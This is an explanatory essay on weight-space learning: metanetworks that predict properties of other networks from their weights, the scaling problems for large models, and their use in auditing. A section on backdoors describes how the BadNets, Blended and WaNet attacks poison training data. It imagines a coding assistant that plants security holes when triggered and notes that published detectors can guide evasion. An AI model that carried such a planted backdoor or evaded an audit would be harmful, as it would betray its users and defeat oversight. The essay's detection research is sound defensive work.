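# Scaling weight-space learning to large models and using it to audit them

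## How one network can read another's weights, and why size is a problem

Weight-space learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train one model to predict something about another from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights themselves are the data, whereas researchers usually study a neural network by running it on inputs and looking at the outputs. Early work, around 2020, used image classifiers with a few thousand weights. Large language models have billions, and some of the people who want to inspect them are looking for things that running the model may never reveal, such as a planted behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers.

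A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights of a trained network. For each layer, it holds a matrix of weights and usually a list of biases, which are constants the layer adds to its result. A metanetwork is a learned model that takes another network's weights as input and predicts something about that network or edits it. To train one, researchers need a model zoo, which is a collection of trained networks, and a label for each network, such as its measured accuracy. They then use ordinary supervised learning, with each network as one training example.

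The order of the numbers in a checkpoint is partly arbitrary, which makes the checkpoint harder for another network to read. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output might compute W₂σ(W₁x), where σ turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the rows of W₁ are (1, 2) and (3, −1), and W₂ is (4, 5). For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons produce 3 and 2, and the output is 4×3 + 5×2 = 22. Swapping the two hidden neurons means exchanging the rows of W₁ and the entries of W₂. The hidden neurons then produce 2 and 3, and the output is 5×2 + 4×3 = 22. The two versions agree on every other input as well, but the first checkpoint is the list 1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 5 and the second is 3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 4, which differs in every position.

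Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weight matrices but not the function it computes, a property called permutation symmetry. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) traces the observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, and a layer of only 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orderings. A metanetwork that takes in a flat list of weights has to learn from examples that all these orderings represent the same function.

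It is better to build the symmetry into the architecture. Navon and colleagues worked out which layers respect it when the input is a simple fully connected network. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that suits more kinds of network. Its graph metanetwork treats neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and passes messages between them. In each round, every node adds up messages computed from its neighbours and the weights on the connecting edges, then updates its own state. The edges update too. The model then pools everything into one prediction. Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change the prediction.

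### The Small CNN Zoo

Later work keeps returning to an experiment that needed none of these methods. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, and released them as the Small CNN Zoo. Each network had 4,970 weights. The team trained equal numbers to recognise handwritten digits, items of clothing, the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and house numbers. For each dataset, they drew 30,000 random training recipes, varying the optimizer, the learning rate, the share of the data and several other settings. They used each recipe only once so that nearly identical networks could not end up in both the training and test sets of networks.

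They then summarized each network as 56 numbers. For each of its four layers, they computed seven statistics for the weights and the same seven for the biases: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. These statistics stay the same when neurons swap places, so the summary respects permutation symmetry. A standard predictor built from decision trees then estimated test accuracy from the 56 numbers.

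The measure of success was R², which compares the predictor's squared error with that of the best constant guess. A score of 0 means no improvement on the constant, and 1 means no error. A predictor given the statistics reached an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, depending on the dataset. One given all 4,970 weights did slightly worse, at 0.970 to 0.989. One given only the training recipe reached 0.918 to 0.935, so the weights contained information that was harder to get from the recipe.

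Part of that score was probably easy to achieve, because a predictor that only detected failed training would already get a fair share of the R². On CIFAR-10, the most common accuracy in the zoo was around 10 percent, the same as random guessing, and the best network reached only 56 percent. Among the networks trained with two popular optimizers, the largest bias in the final layer was enough to separate the failed runs from the good ones.

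A predictor can also get the order of the networks right while getting the numbers wrong. Rank correlation measures how well it orders them. Unterthiner and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the predictor ranks correctly minus the share it ranks the wrong way round. Perfect ranking gives 1, random ranking about 0 and reversed ranking −1. On new networks from the same dataset, τ was 0.85 to 0.93. When the predictor learned from one dataset and ranked networks from another, τ fell to between 0.60 and 0.80.

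The team also tried 216 larger networks that another group had trained. These were ResNets, which have a different design, so the team could use only the 14 statistics of the final layer because the other layers did not match those of the earlier networks. For test accuracy, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three network widths in that collection. A τ of 0.28 means that about 64 pairs in 100 are in the right order, compared with 50 by chance. That is a real signal, but too weak for certifying a model.

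### Three obstacles to larger models

Methods trained on that zoo are hard to extend to modern language models because these models have far more parameters, few large trained models are available to learn from, and the zoo's networks differ from the checkpoints people use.

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, roughly 35 million times as many as a network in the Small CNN Zoo. A graph metanetwork keeps at least one edge in memory for nearly every parameter, with a set of features for each edge, and does so again for every round of message passing. Doubling the width of the input network quadruples the number of edges. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports that, for an image model of about 21 million parameters, a plain graph metanetwork with more than one layer of message passing did not fit on a 64-gigabyte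 H100, a data-centre GPU. The paper's own design handles larger models, with tens of millions of parameters, but these are still thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. Summary statistics avoid this growth in memory entirely, since they reduce a layer of any size to the same small number of values, but they discard the information about which neuron connects to which.

Larger networks also come with fewer examples to learn from. Unterthiner and colleagues trained each predictor on 15,000 networks, about three for every weight in one of them. The zoo of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues holds 3,640 checkpoints of a 21-million-parameter model, or nearly 6,000 weights per checkpoint. For the largest models, there is hardly any zoo at all. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) points out that their checkpoints are the rarest because they cost the most to train. Hugging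 Face, the biggest public repository, hosts over a million models, but a metanetwork needs labels as well as weights. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (Falk, Schürholt and colleagues, 2025) gathered 2,200 image models from the site, and about half came with no information on their training data.

Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the networks a metanetwork was trained on and those it is applied to. The fall in τ from about 0.9 to about 0.3 is an early measurement of it. The drift in the raw predictions is worse for someone who needs a yes-or-no answer, because a threshold that works on one population of networks can be badly off on another even where the ranking holds. Most published scores come from a closed-world test, in which the detector has seen the same kinds of attack and model during training, whereas real checkpoints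 vary in architecture, data and training recipe all at once. In security work, an opponent may also create the shift on purpose. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that a published detector can guide attacks designed to evade it.

### Fine-tunes, adapters and weight differences

The scarcity of examples seems less of a problem if they do not have to be large models trained from scratch. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset, and one expensive model can be used to make thousands of them. If the auditor also has a reference checkpoint, meaning a trusted earlier copy, they can subtract its weights from the fine-tune's to get the weight difference.

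Subtraction mostly avoids the permutation problem, because both copies started with their hidden neurons in the same order and a short round of further training is unlikely to change that order. It also cancels whatever the two models have in common, leaving the changes made during the new training. But a flaw that was already in the reference checkpoint cancels too, so the method's reliability depends on how far that checkpoint can be trusted.

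A weight difference is still as large as the model itself, unless the fine-tuning used a more compact form. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the compact form that is now common. The method freezes a d × k weight matrix W₀ and learns an update BA, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is very small. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. A LoRA adapter is the resulting update, stored as a pair of thin matrices for each weight matrix it changes.

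The saving is easy to work out for one matrix in GPT-3, where d and k are both 12,288:

| What is stored for one matrix | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight difference | 12,288 × 12,288 | 150,994,944 |
| LoRA adapter of rank 4 | 2 × 12,288 × 4 | 98,304 |

That is a factor of 1,536. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, but those were ordinary language tasks, and a hidden behaviour may need a higher rank. A metanetwork that reads adapters must handle a new symmetry in place of the old one. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A gives the same product as B and A, so infinitely many pairs encode the same update.

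### What an auditor would ask of the weights

Two kinds of hidden property matter most for audits. A backdoor, which some sources call a trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a request mentions a certain company, and then leave a security hole. A disposition is a general tendency in a model's behaviour, such as flattering users or concealing a goal. It may slightly affect thousands of answers, with no single input that turns it on. Backdoors are easier to study because the researcher who planted one knows exactly which networks have it. Dispositions come in degrees, so someone has to measure them in each network before the networks in a zoo can be labelled.

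Reading weights is a roundabout way to measure a network's accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that running the network on held-out images would be a very strong baseline, and they used weights because they hoped to learn something about training. Reading weights has the advantage when the goal is to find a backdoor, because a behavioural test finds a hidden behaviour only if it happens to use the right input. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need some ten million years to try them all. Clever search does better than blind guessing, and a careless attacker may pick a phrase that turns up in ordinary use, but passing these tests is weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted a backdoor.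 Ma and colleagues raise a similar worry about metanetworks that feed chosen inputs to a network, which may miss whatever those inputs do not expose.

The weights determine what the network does on every input, including those nobody has tested, so any backdoor must be encoded in them. Whether anyone can find it there is an empirical question that the field has been slow to study. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that most work has put performance first and left security largely unexplored.

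An audit can investigate whether something is wrong with a checkpoint, what is wrong, and what triggers it, in increasing order of difficulty.

Answering "Is something wrong?" requires a single suspicion score for each model. The common measure for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad model above a random clean one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a better guide than accuracy when bad models are the minority. In tests by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, one of the comparison detectors classified 82 percent of networks correctly but missed every backdoored one. Its AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing. But AUROC doesn't account for how rare bad models are in practice. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models will raise more than fifty false alarms for every backdoored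 model it catches.

To identify what is wrong with a model, a metanetwork must output a category or a description. A metanetwork trained on labelled attacks can choose only among the kinds it has seen, so it is of little use against a new kind. Training one to write descriptions requires a model zoo in which every model comes with a description in words.

"What triggers it?" is harder still, because the answer is one particular input out of an astronomical number. That answer is also the only one of the three that an auditor can check directly, by running the proposed trigger through the model and seeing whether the backdoor fires. With a suspicion score, the auditor has to trust the detector. Many dispositions have no trigger, and for those an auditor has to rely on a good account of what is wrong.

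## Reading image models of tens of millions of parameters

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report that metanetworks that respect permutation symmetry had mostly been applied to networks of tens of thousands of parameters, and they found one exception. Their design handles image models of up to 86 million parameters. It does most of its message passing on a graph with about a hundred nodes, but it must process every weight once to build that graph.

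### One list of numbers per weight

A flat graph metanetwork, such as the one Lim and colleagues designed, passes messages only between individual neurons and computes a list of numbers for every weight. During training, it must store the lists from every round of message passing because backpropagation uses all of them.

Take a plain network with L layers of d neurons each. Its graph has about Ld nodes and Ld² edges. If the metanetwork runs K rounds of message passing and keeps w numbers per edge, then

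- memory grows in proportion to L d² K w;
- running time grows in proportion to L d² K w², since updating a list of w numbers means multiplying it by matrices with about w² entries.

Running fewer rounds saves memory but limits what information the metanetwork can combine. Information travels one edge per round, so it needs about L rounds to get from the first layer of an L-layer network to the last. In the graph of the 21-million-parameter vision transformer that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used, the two most distant nodes are 27 edges apart. One round of flat message passing took 51.8 of their GPU's 64 gigabytes for a training step on a single network, leaving too little memory for a second round.

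The exception was a system for speeding up training. In *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues (2024) built a graph metanetwork that predicts a network's future weights from five recent snapshots. Every thousand steps, the training program jumps to the predicted weights and continues from there. The team trained the metanetwork on about 1.6 million snapshots from 1,000 small networks of 14,000 to 1.6 million parameters, then used it on larger networks. It cut the number of training steps by about 40 percent for a language model of 7 million parameters, 15 percent for one of 29 million and 30 percent for one of 111 million in the style of Meta's Llama 3.

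The largest of these models was about 70 times the size of anything in the metanetwork's training set. At the metanetwork's usual width of 128 numbers per edge, Knyazev and colleagues could pass messages along only a random 5 percent of the edges without running out of memory. Even then, a prediction took 13 seconds and 77 gigabytes of memory. Sampling edges is reasonable for forecasting, where neighbouring weights probably follow similar trends and a bad guess adds a few training steps. It would be riskier in an audit, because a planted behaviour might depend on a small set of connections that the sample mostly leaves out.

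### Pooling neurons into heads, layers and blocks

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues start from the same graph of neurons but run only one round of message passing on it. They then merge all the neurons of a component into one node and all the weights between two components into one edge, and run the remaining rounds on this smaller graph. To merge a group, the metanetwork takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of its members' lists, which do not depend on the members' order, and passes them through a small learned network.

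The components come from the architecture of the inspected network. In a ResNet, neurons form layers and layers form blocks. A vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, has an extra level because each attention layer consists of several heads. A head uses "query" and "key" matrices to compute how much each patch draws on every other patch, and a "value" matrix to compute what it takes from them.

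Attention heads limit which neurons can be reordered without changing a model's output. Neurons can be reordered within a head if the query and key matrices change together, and whole heads can be swapped, but moving a single neuron from one head to another usually changes the output. Earlier graph constructions treated such moves as symmetries. When Knyazev and colleagues corrected the construction for their metanetwork, the average saving in training steps rose from 37 to 49 percent, and on one of the language tasks it rose from 13 to 49 percent. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues likewise give each head its own groups of nodes, which they can then merge head by head.

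For the vision transformer, the graph shrinks as follows:

| Level | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neurons | 46,951 | 19,817,472 |
| Heads | 208 | 363 |
| Layers | 88 | 123 |

With k₁ rounds of width w₁ on the neuron graph and k₂ rounds of width w₂ on the layer graph, memory now grows in proportion to L d² (k₁ + 1) w₁ + L k₂ w₂. Time follows the same formula with both widths squared. The factor d² no longer multiplies the rounds on the layer graph. For a network with 12 layers of 1,000 neurons and both widths set to 64, one round on the neuron graph plus the pooling step requires storing about 1.5 billion numbers, and each further round on the layer graph adds 768.

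The measurements agree with the formula. On ResNet-18, an image classifier of about 11 million parameters, the flat metanetwork ran out of memory beyond three rounds, while the computing resources the hierarchical one needed barely changed up to 17. The team also found a way to do the single round on the neuron graph with less computation per weight than ordinary message passing. Their "row-column" layer updates each weight's list using averages over its row, its column and its whole matrix. For the vision transformer, this version needed 13.2 gigabytes per training step. It was also the only version that could process an 86-million-parameter transformer on a single GPU.

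### Predicting accuracy

The team built new zoos to test the design because it judged existing collections of comparable models too uniform or only partly public. The ResNet-18 zoo comes from 1,600 training runs on CIFAR-10, with randomly varied learning rate, random seed and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The experiments used 8,000 checkpoints, five from each run. The vision transformer zoo has 3,640 checkpoints from 728 runs. Each run fine-tuned one of five pretrained models, called backbones, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The runs differed in optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and batch size. In both zoos, all checkpoints from a run went into the same split, so a metanetwork never trained on an earlier snapshot of a test network.

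A third zoo contains 5,075 vision transformer checkpoints ranging from 2 to 86 million parameters. The team made them by cutting down eight larger backbones and fine-tuning the results. The main comparison on this zoo used only models of 2 to 48 million parameters, because training the flat metanetwork on larger ones took too much computing power. The test networks had architectures that did not appear in training, but their sizes were within the same range.

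The table gives Kendall's τ for predicted accuracy. "Layer statistics" is a predictor of the kind Unterthiner and colleagues introduced, and "hierarchical" is the three-level version with the row-column layer.

| Method | ResNet-18, 10% of training set | ResNet-18, full training set | Vision transformer, 21 million | Vision transformers, 2 to 48 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Layer statistics | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
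| Flat | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| Hierarchical | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.849 |

Pooling made no difference to the ranking with the full ResNet-18 training set, but it helped with a tenth of the data (560 checkpoints). The smaller set is more relevant to large models, for which checkpoints are scarce. SANE, which turns weight matrices into sequences of tokens, did worse than the layer statistics on this zoo, though it had about a fifth of the data its developers had used. On the larger transformers, the flat metanetwork did worse than even the layer statistics.

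Some of that last gap is due to limited GPU memory. On a zoo of tiny transformers with about 20,000 parameters, where memory was not a limit, the team increased the flat metanetwork from two rounds to eight. Its τ rose from 0.856 to 0.916, close to the hierarchical version's 0.919, but training took more than twice as long. A flat metanetwork can therefore probably match pooling with enough rounds, but for models of 21 million parameters, that many rounds don't fit in the GPU's memory. The hierarchical metanetwork in the main transformer test was also several times larger than the flat one, but a version with the same number of parameters as the flat one still reached 0.936.

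Message passing between individual neurons mattered little for predicting the accuracy of ResNet-18 models. When the team removed it and pooled the weights' initial representations directly, τ was 0.851 with a tenth of the data and 0.898 with all of it, about the same as before. The improvement over layer statistics came from message passing between layers, but it depends on the property being predicted. With a tenth of the training data, layer statistics best predicted how well a ResNet-18 performs on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, with a τ of 0.847 against 0.839 for the best hierarchical version.

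### Unfamiliar backbones and larger models

Most of these scores come from test networks that closely resemble the training networks. In the 21-million-parameter zoo, every backbone has fine-tunes on both sides of the split, so a metanetwork can do well partly by recognising which backbone a checkpoint came from. To check this, the team removed one backbone from training and tested on its fine-tunes. τ was 0.20 for the hierarchical metanetwork, 0.11 for the flat one and roughly zero for the layer statistics. R² was negative for all three, meaning that always guessing the average accuracy would have produced smaller errors.

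This result is bad for auditing because developers regularly release new base models, and an auditor would want to inspect fine-tunes of a new one without first building a model zoo from it. Here, changing the pretraining run removed most of the signal even though the architecture and fine-tuning task stayed the same.

Predictions were also poor for larger networks. The team held back nine architectures of 60 to 86 million parameters from the mixed-size zoo as a stress test. The hierarchical metanetwork's τ fell from 0.849 to 0.207, while the layer statistics still reached 0.445. The statistics ranked the networks better, but their predicted values were far off, with an R² of −1.112 against 0.046 for the metanetwork. The larger networks were also much more accurate than the training networks, averaging 83 percent against 55, so the test does not isolate the effect of size. Kalogeropoulos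 and colleagues consider this kind of extrapolation outside the scope of their work, but training on small networks and testing on large ones is the main question for Ma and colleagues.

### Detecting backdoors in ResNet-18

The backdoor test used three known attacks on image classifiers. In each, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and relabels them as one chosen class. BadNets puts a small white patch in a corner of the image. Blended uses the same patch, made mostly transparent. WaNet warps the whole image too slightly for people to notice. The team trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 models per attack on CIFAR-10, poisoning between 5 and 50 percent of the training images.

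Every backdoored model had a clean twin with the same training settings and random seed, and the two always went into the same split. This stopped a detector from using the training recipe as a clue. For each attack, a detector learned to separate clean models from backdoored ones, and the team then measured its AUROC on new models, averaging over three training runs of the detector:

| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
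|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Layer statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Flat | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical, message passing between layers | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical, graph transformer between layers | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The best detector replaced message passing on the layer graph with a graph transformer, which lets distant layers exchange information directly. It detected at least 99 percent of the backdoored models in each test. The flat metanetwork failed on the two subtler attacks. On Blended, it flagged every model as backdoored, so its accuracy was 9 percent, the share of test models that had a backdoor.

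The layer statistics are the most informative row. They ignore which neuron connects to which, yet came close to a perfect AUROC on all three attacks, so these backdoors must leave a coarse mark on the weights. They did less well at the yes-or-no decision, missing more than a fifth of the BadNets models. The coarse mark may be due to the amount of poisoning, which ranged from 2,500 relabelled images (5% of CIFAR-10's training set) to 25,000. The clean twins had no relabelled images, so a detector might succeed by picking up the effects of mass relabelling, which a careful attacker would try to keep small. Adding clean models with ordinary labelling errors to the test would help settle this.

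The test also used one architecture and one dataset, and each detector faced only the kind of attack it had trained on. None of the reported tests checked whether a detector trained on two of the attacks would catch the third. The near-perfect scores show that a metanetwork can find backdoors in networks of 11 million parameters when it has labelled examples of the same attack. They are little evidence of how well it would detect an unknown attack, and the collapse on an unfamiliar backbone is a reason for pessimism. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn against treating a clean result as a guarantee of safety.

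### The arithmetic at 70 billion parameters

Consider a dense language model with 70 billion parameters, where "dense" means that it uses all its weights for every token. At roughly one edge per weight, its graph has 70 billion edges. That is about 3,500 times as many as the vision transformer's 19.8 million. If a metanetwork keeps 32 numbers per edge and stores each in sixteen bits, or two bytes, it needs

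70 billion × 32 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.5 terabytes.

That would fill about 70 of the 64-gigabyte GPUs used in these experiments, and it covers only one set of lists. The model's own weights take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision. Training requires more memory because the metanetwork must also keep intermediate results. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found that memory use grows in proportion to the size of the input network, so their 13.2 gigabytes per training step would become more than 40 terabytes.

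Even with pooling, the metanetwork has to make this first pass over the weights. The layer graph of a 70-billion-parameter model would be tiny, but building it requires computing a list for every weight and then averaging the lists. This pass is the "+ 1" in the memory formula. Setting k₁ to zero eliminates message passing between neurons and leaves memory use proportional to L d² w₁. Plain layer statistics avoid the lists, but someone has to decide in advance which statistics matter.

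The 4.5 terabytes need not all be in memory at once. Knyazev and colleagues point out that a program can handle a fraction of the parameters at a time, which saves memory but takes longer, and averages are easy to accumulate this way. The row-column version took 0.227 seconds to process the 21-million-parameter transformer. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take only about 12 minutes on one GPU.

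Training the metanetwork would take far longer, but a large developer could probably do it. A training step that takes 0.563 seconds would scale to about half an hour for a 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 96 passes through 2,548 checkpoints, the number in the vision transformer experiment's training set, would take about 14 years on one GPU, or five days on a thousand if the work divides perfectly. The checkpoints are harder to get. A zoo of 3,640 full copies of a model that size would occupy about 510 terabytes, and someone would first have to train and label them.

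## Training on narrow networks and testing on wide ones

Training a metanetwork on small networks and then using it on large ones would take far less compute than training it on large ones. Ma and colleagues tested whether this can work when the large networks are wider (have more neurons per layer) but have the same number of layers.

A graph metanetwork accepts networks of any width because it applies the same learned functions to every neuron and every connection. But the usual design doesn't ensure sensible predictions at widths it wasn't trained on, and earlier attempts on slightly wider networks had limited success. Ma and colleagues changed the design so that predictions generalize across widths, and they studied how the way the wide networks were trained affects the result.

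### Copying neurons without changing the function

We can double the hidden layer of the example network with two hidden neurons by copying each hidden neuron along with its incoming weights, then splitting its outgoing weight equally between the two copies.

| | Narrow network | Widened network |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (1, 2), (1, 2), (3, −1), (3, −1) |
| W₂ | (4, 5) | (2, 2, 2.5, 2.5) |
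| Hidden neurons for input (1, 1) | 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Output | 4×3 + 5×2 = 22 | 2×3 + 2×3 + 2.5×2 + 2.5×2 = 22 |

Ma and colleagues call this duplication widening. In a deeper network, it replaces every neuron in each hidden layer with k copies and divides every weight leaving that layer by k, while the biases stay the same. Each hidden layer then produces the same values as before, each repeated k times, so the network's output is unchanged for every input.

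An ordinary graph metanetwork generally gives these two networks different predictions, since it reads different weights and adds up more of them in the wide one. Three changes make the predictions identical. The metanetwork first multiplies each weight by the number of neurons feeding into that layer (fan-in rescaling), so the output weights become 8 and 10 in the narrow network and 8, 8, 10 and 10 in the wide one. Each neuron then takes the mean of its incoming messages instead of the sum. If the messages were simply the rescaled weights, the sums would be 18 and 36, but both means would be 9. For the final prediction, the metanetwork averages the neurons of each hidden layer separately, because layers may have grown by different factors. It can read input and output neurons one by one because their number never changes.

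The team checked this on untrained metanetworks. With all three changes, the outputs for a network and its widened copy differed by at most 3 in 10 million, which is rounding error. Removing any one of the changes made the difference more than a thousand times larger.

A more familiar way to widen a network is to add dead neurons, whose output is always zero. Ma and colleagues decided against building this into the metanetwork because every neuron in a trained network contributes to the output, so a real wide network is unlikely to resemble a narrow one with dead neurons added. They also found that their design could not handle both kinds of widening.

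### Why identical answers for exact copies are not enough

A wide network trained from scratch is never an exact copy of a narrow one. For predictions to transfer from narrow networks to wide ones, two networks that compute nearly the same function should therefore receive nearly the same prediction. This property is called continuity, and it depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of weights.

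Ma and colleagues use the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. They multiply the norm of a matrix with n inputs and m outputs by √(n/m) so that widening a network by duplication doesn't change the result. They prove that, for weights of bounded size, networks that are close by this measure compute similar functions, however wide they are.

The three changes do not guarantee continuity in this sense. For example, two hidden layers of n neurons each could be connected by a matrix whose entries are all +1/n or −1/n, in a pattern that makes its rows perpendicular. The spectral norm of this matrix is 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256, so the matrix acts more and more like a matrix of zeros as the width grows. Fan-in rescaling, however, turns its entries into +1 and −1. A metanetwork that averages their absolute values would output 1 at every width, but 0 for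 a matrix of zeros.

Another weakness is that copies need not share a weight equally. In the widened example, W₂ could also be (4, 0, 5, 0), and the output is still 4×3 + 5×2 = 22. After rescaling, these weights become 16, 0, 20 and 0. If the metanetwork's message function squares each weight, the mean message is 82 for the narrow network and the equal split, but 164 for the unequal split.

Both weaknesses arise because the metanetwork can apply any learned function to a single weight. The team's "matrix-product" version removes that freedom. If hⱼ is the list of numbers that the metanetwork holds for neuron j, A is a learned matrix and n is the fan-in, the message from neuron j to neuron i is

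n Wᵢⱼ A hⱼ.

The mean of the n messages is the sum of Wᵢⱼ A hⱼ over all j. The weights now act only through matrix multiplication, just as they do when the inspected network processes an input. Copies of a neuron have the same list h, so only their total outgoing weight matters. For example, 4h + 0h equals 2h + 2h. A matrix with a small spectral norm can have only a small effect on the lists. In a numerical check with the perpendicular pattern, the difference between the matrix-product metanetwork's output and its output for all zeros fell from 0.0021 at width 16 to 0.00013 at width 256. With only the three earlier changes, the difference stayed near 0.005.

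This version also stores no list of numbers per weight, which was the main use of memory in a flat metanetwork. However, it cannot examine weights one at a time, so it has no direct way to compute the maximum or the quartiles of a layer's weights. Statistics of that kind separated backdoored ResNet-18 models from clean ones almost perfectly. Ma and colleagues saw no loss of performance in their experiments, but those did not include backdoors.

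### Two rules for training at a new width

Whether a wide network resembles a narrow one depends partly on how its developer adjusts the training settings. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses the term "parameterization" for a rule that sets how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. Ma and colleagues compared the default in the software library PyTorch, which they call standard parameterization, with maximal-update parameterization, or μP. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) introduced μP to update every weight matrix as much as possible without making the network's activations or outputs grow without bound.

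The table shows some of the differences for networks trained with AdamW, a common optimizer.

| When the width doubles | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting variance of weights between hidden layers | halves | halves |
| Starting variance of output weights | halves | falls to a quarter |
| Learning rate for both kinds of weight | stays the same | halves |

Under μP, networks of different widths train similarly, so a developer can tune the settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Ma and colleagues relied on this similarity to apply a metanetwork to networks wider than those it was trained on. They made the two rules identical at the training width, so the metanetworks learned from the same kind of network under either rule and only the wider test networks differed.

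### Testing at up to 42 times the training width

In the first task, the metanetwork had to work out what a picture shows from the weights of a small network that stores only that picture. Each small network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its brightness. One dataset used pictures of handwritten digits, and the other used pictures of clothing. In the second task, the metanetwork predicted the accuracy of image classifiers with the same design as those in the Small CNN Zoo, trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 or the house-number photographs.

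| Dataset | Training networks | Training width | Largest test width | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 51,000 | 24 | 1,024 | 42.7 |
| Clothing | 56,000 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 8,000 | 16 | 512 | 32 |
| House-number classifiers | 8,000 | 16 | 512 | 32 |

For the classifiers, width means the number of channels per layer. Going from 16 to 512 channels increases the parameter count from 4,970 to about 4.7 million, a factor of about 950. The team trained 1,000 test networks at each width from fresh random weights and chose each metanetwork's settings using only networks of the training width.

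On all four datasets, the three changes improved predictions for wider networks, and the matrix-product version improved them further. Every metanetwork did much better on networks trained under μP than on those trained under the standard rule. Only the matrix-product version, when used on μP networks, scored nearly the same at all widths.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the three changes mainly corrected the scale of a metanetwork's predictions. This metanetwork also respects scaling symmetry, which means that in many networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. On 512-channel classifiers trained under μP, the original version had a Kendall's τ of 0.761 but an R² of −1.450. With the three changes, τ was 0.756 and R² rose to 0.714. The original already ranked the wide networks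 well, and the best possible shift and rescaling of its predictions would have raised its R² to 0.682.

Someone choosing the best model from a pool could have used the original version, but an auditor with a fixed threshold would first need labelled networks at the new width to correct the scale.

Some of μP's advantage comes from easier test networks. Under the standard rule, the wide networks changed more in quality:

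| At the largest test width | Standard | μP |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10: rise in median accuracy since the training width | 15.4 points | 6.2 points |
| CIFAR-10: networks within the central 98% of training accuracies | 68% | 86% |
| Digits: networks that reproduce their image poorly | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Clothing: networks that reproduce their image poorly | 19.5% | 2.7% |

Wide networks are harder for a metanetwork to handle when they are better or worse than any it trained on. Ma and colleagues even retuned the learning rate at each width for the image-storing networks under the standard rule, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0005 for the digits. They argue that metanetwork accuracy on this task fell too much for poor image quality to fully explain the drop. That seems reasonable for the digits, where nearly all the networks still stored their image well.

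### What the theorems guarantee

Ma and colleagues proved two theorems about the gap between a metanetwork's average error on networks of the width it was trained on and on networks of any larger width. In both, the gap shrinks to zero as the training width grows, provided all the inspected networks are fully connected and follow μP.

One theorem for networks with a single hidden layer applies to both the matrix-product version and the version with only the three changes. The property to predict must depend only on the function the network computes and change gradually as that function changes. Under μP, each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights behave like an independent draw from one distribution, which is the same at every width, so a wider network just contains more draws. Under the standard rule, the normalized spectral norm grows like the square root of the width even before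 training, so networks of different widths become less alike.

That argument fails with two or more hidden layers. Doubling an n-by-n matrix by duplication gives a matrix of rank at most n, whereas a random matrix of twice the width has more than n sizeable independent directions, so a gap remains between them in the spectral norm, at least at the start of training. For deeper networks, the other theorem covers only the matrix-product version and uses a different argument. Because this metanetwork only multiplies, averages and applies simple functions, infinite-width theory can be used to track both its calculation and the training that produced the weights. The theorem applies only to properties that a matrix-product metanetwork can represent exactly, or that are smooth functions of the network's outputs on a fixed, finite list of inputs.

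A score on a fixed validation set can meet that condition. The condition is harder to meet for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because no fixed list of inputs is sure to include the trigger.

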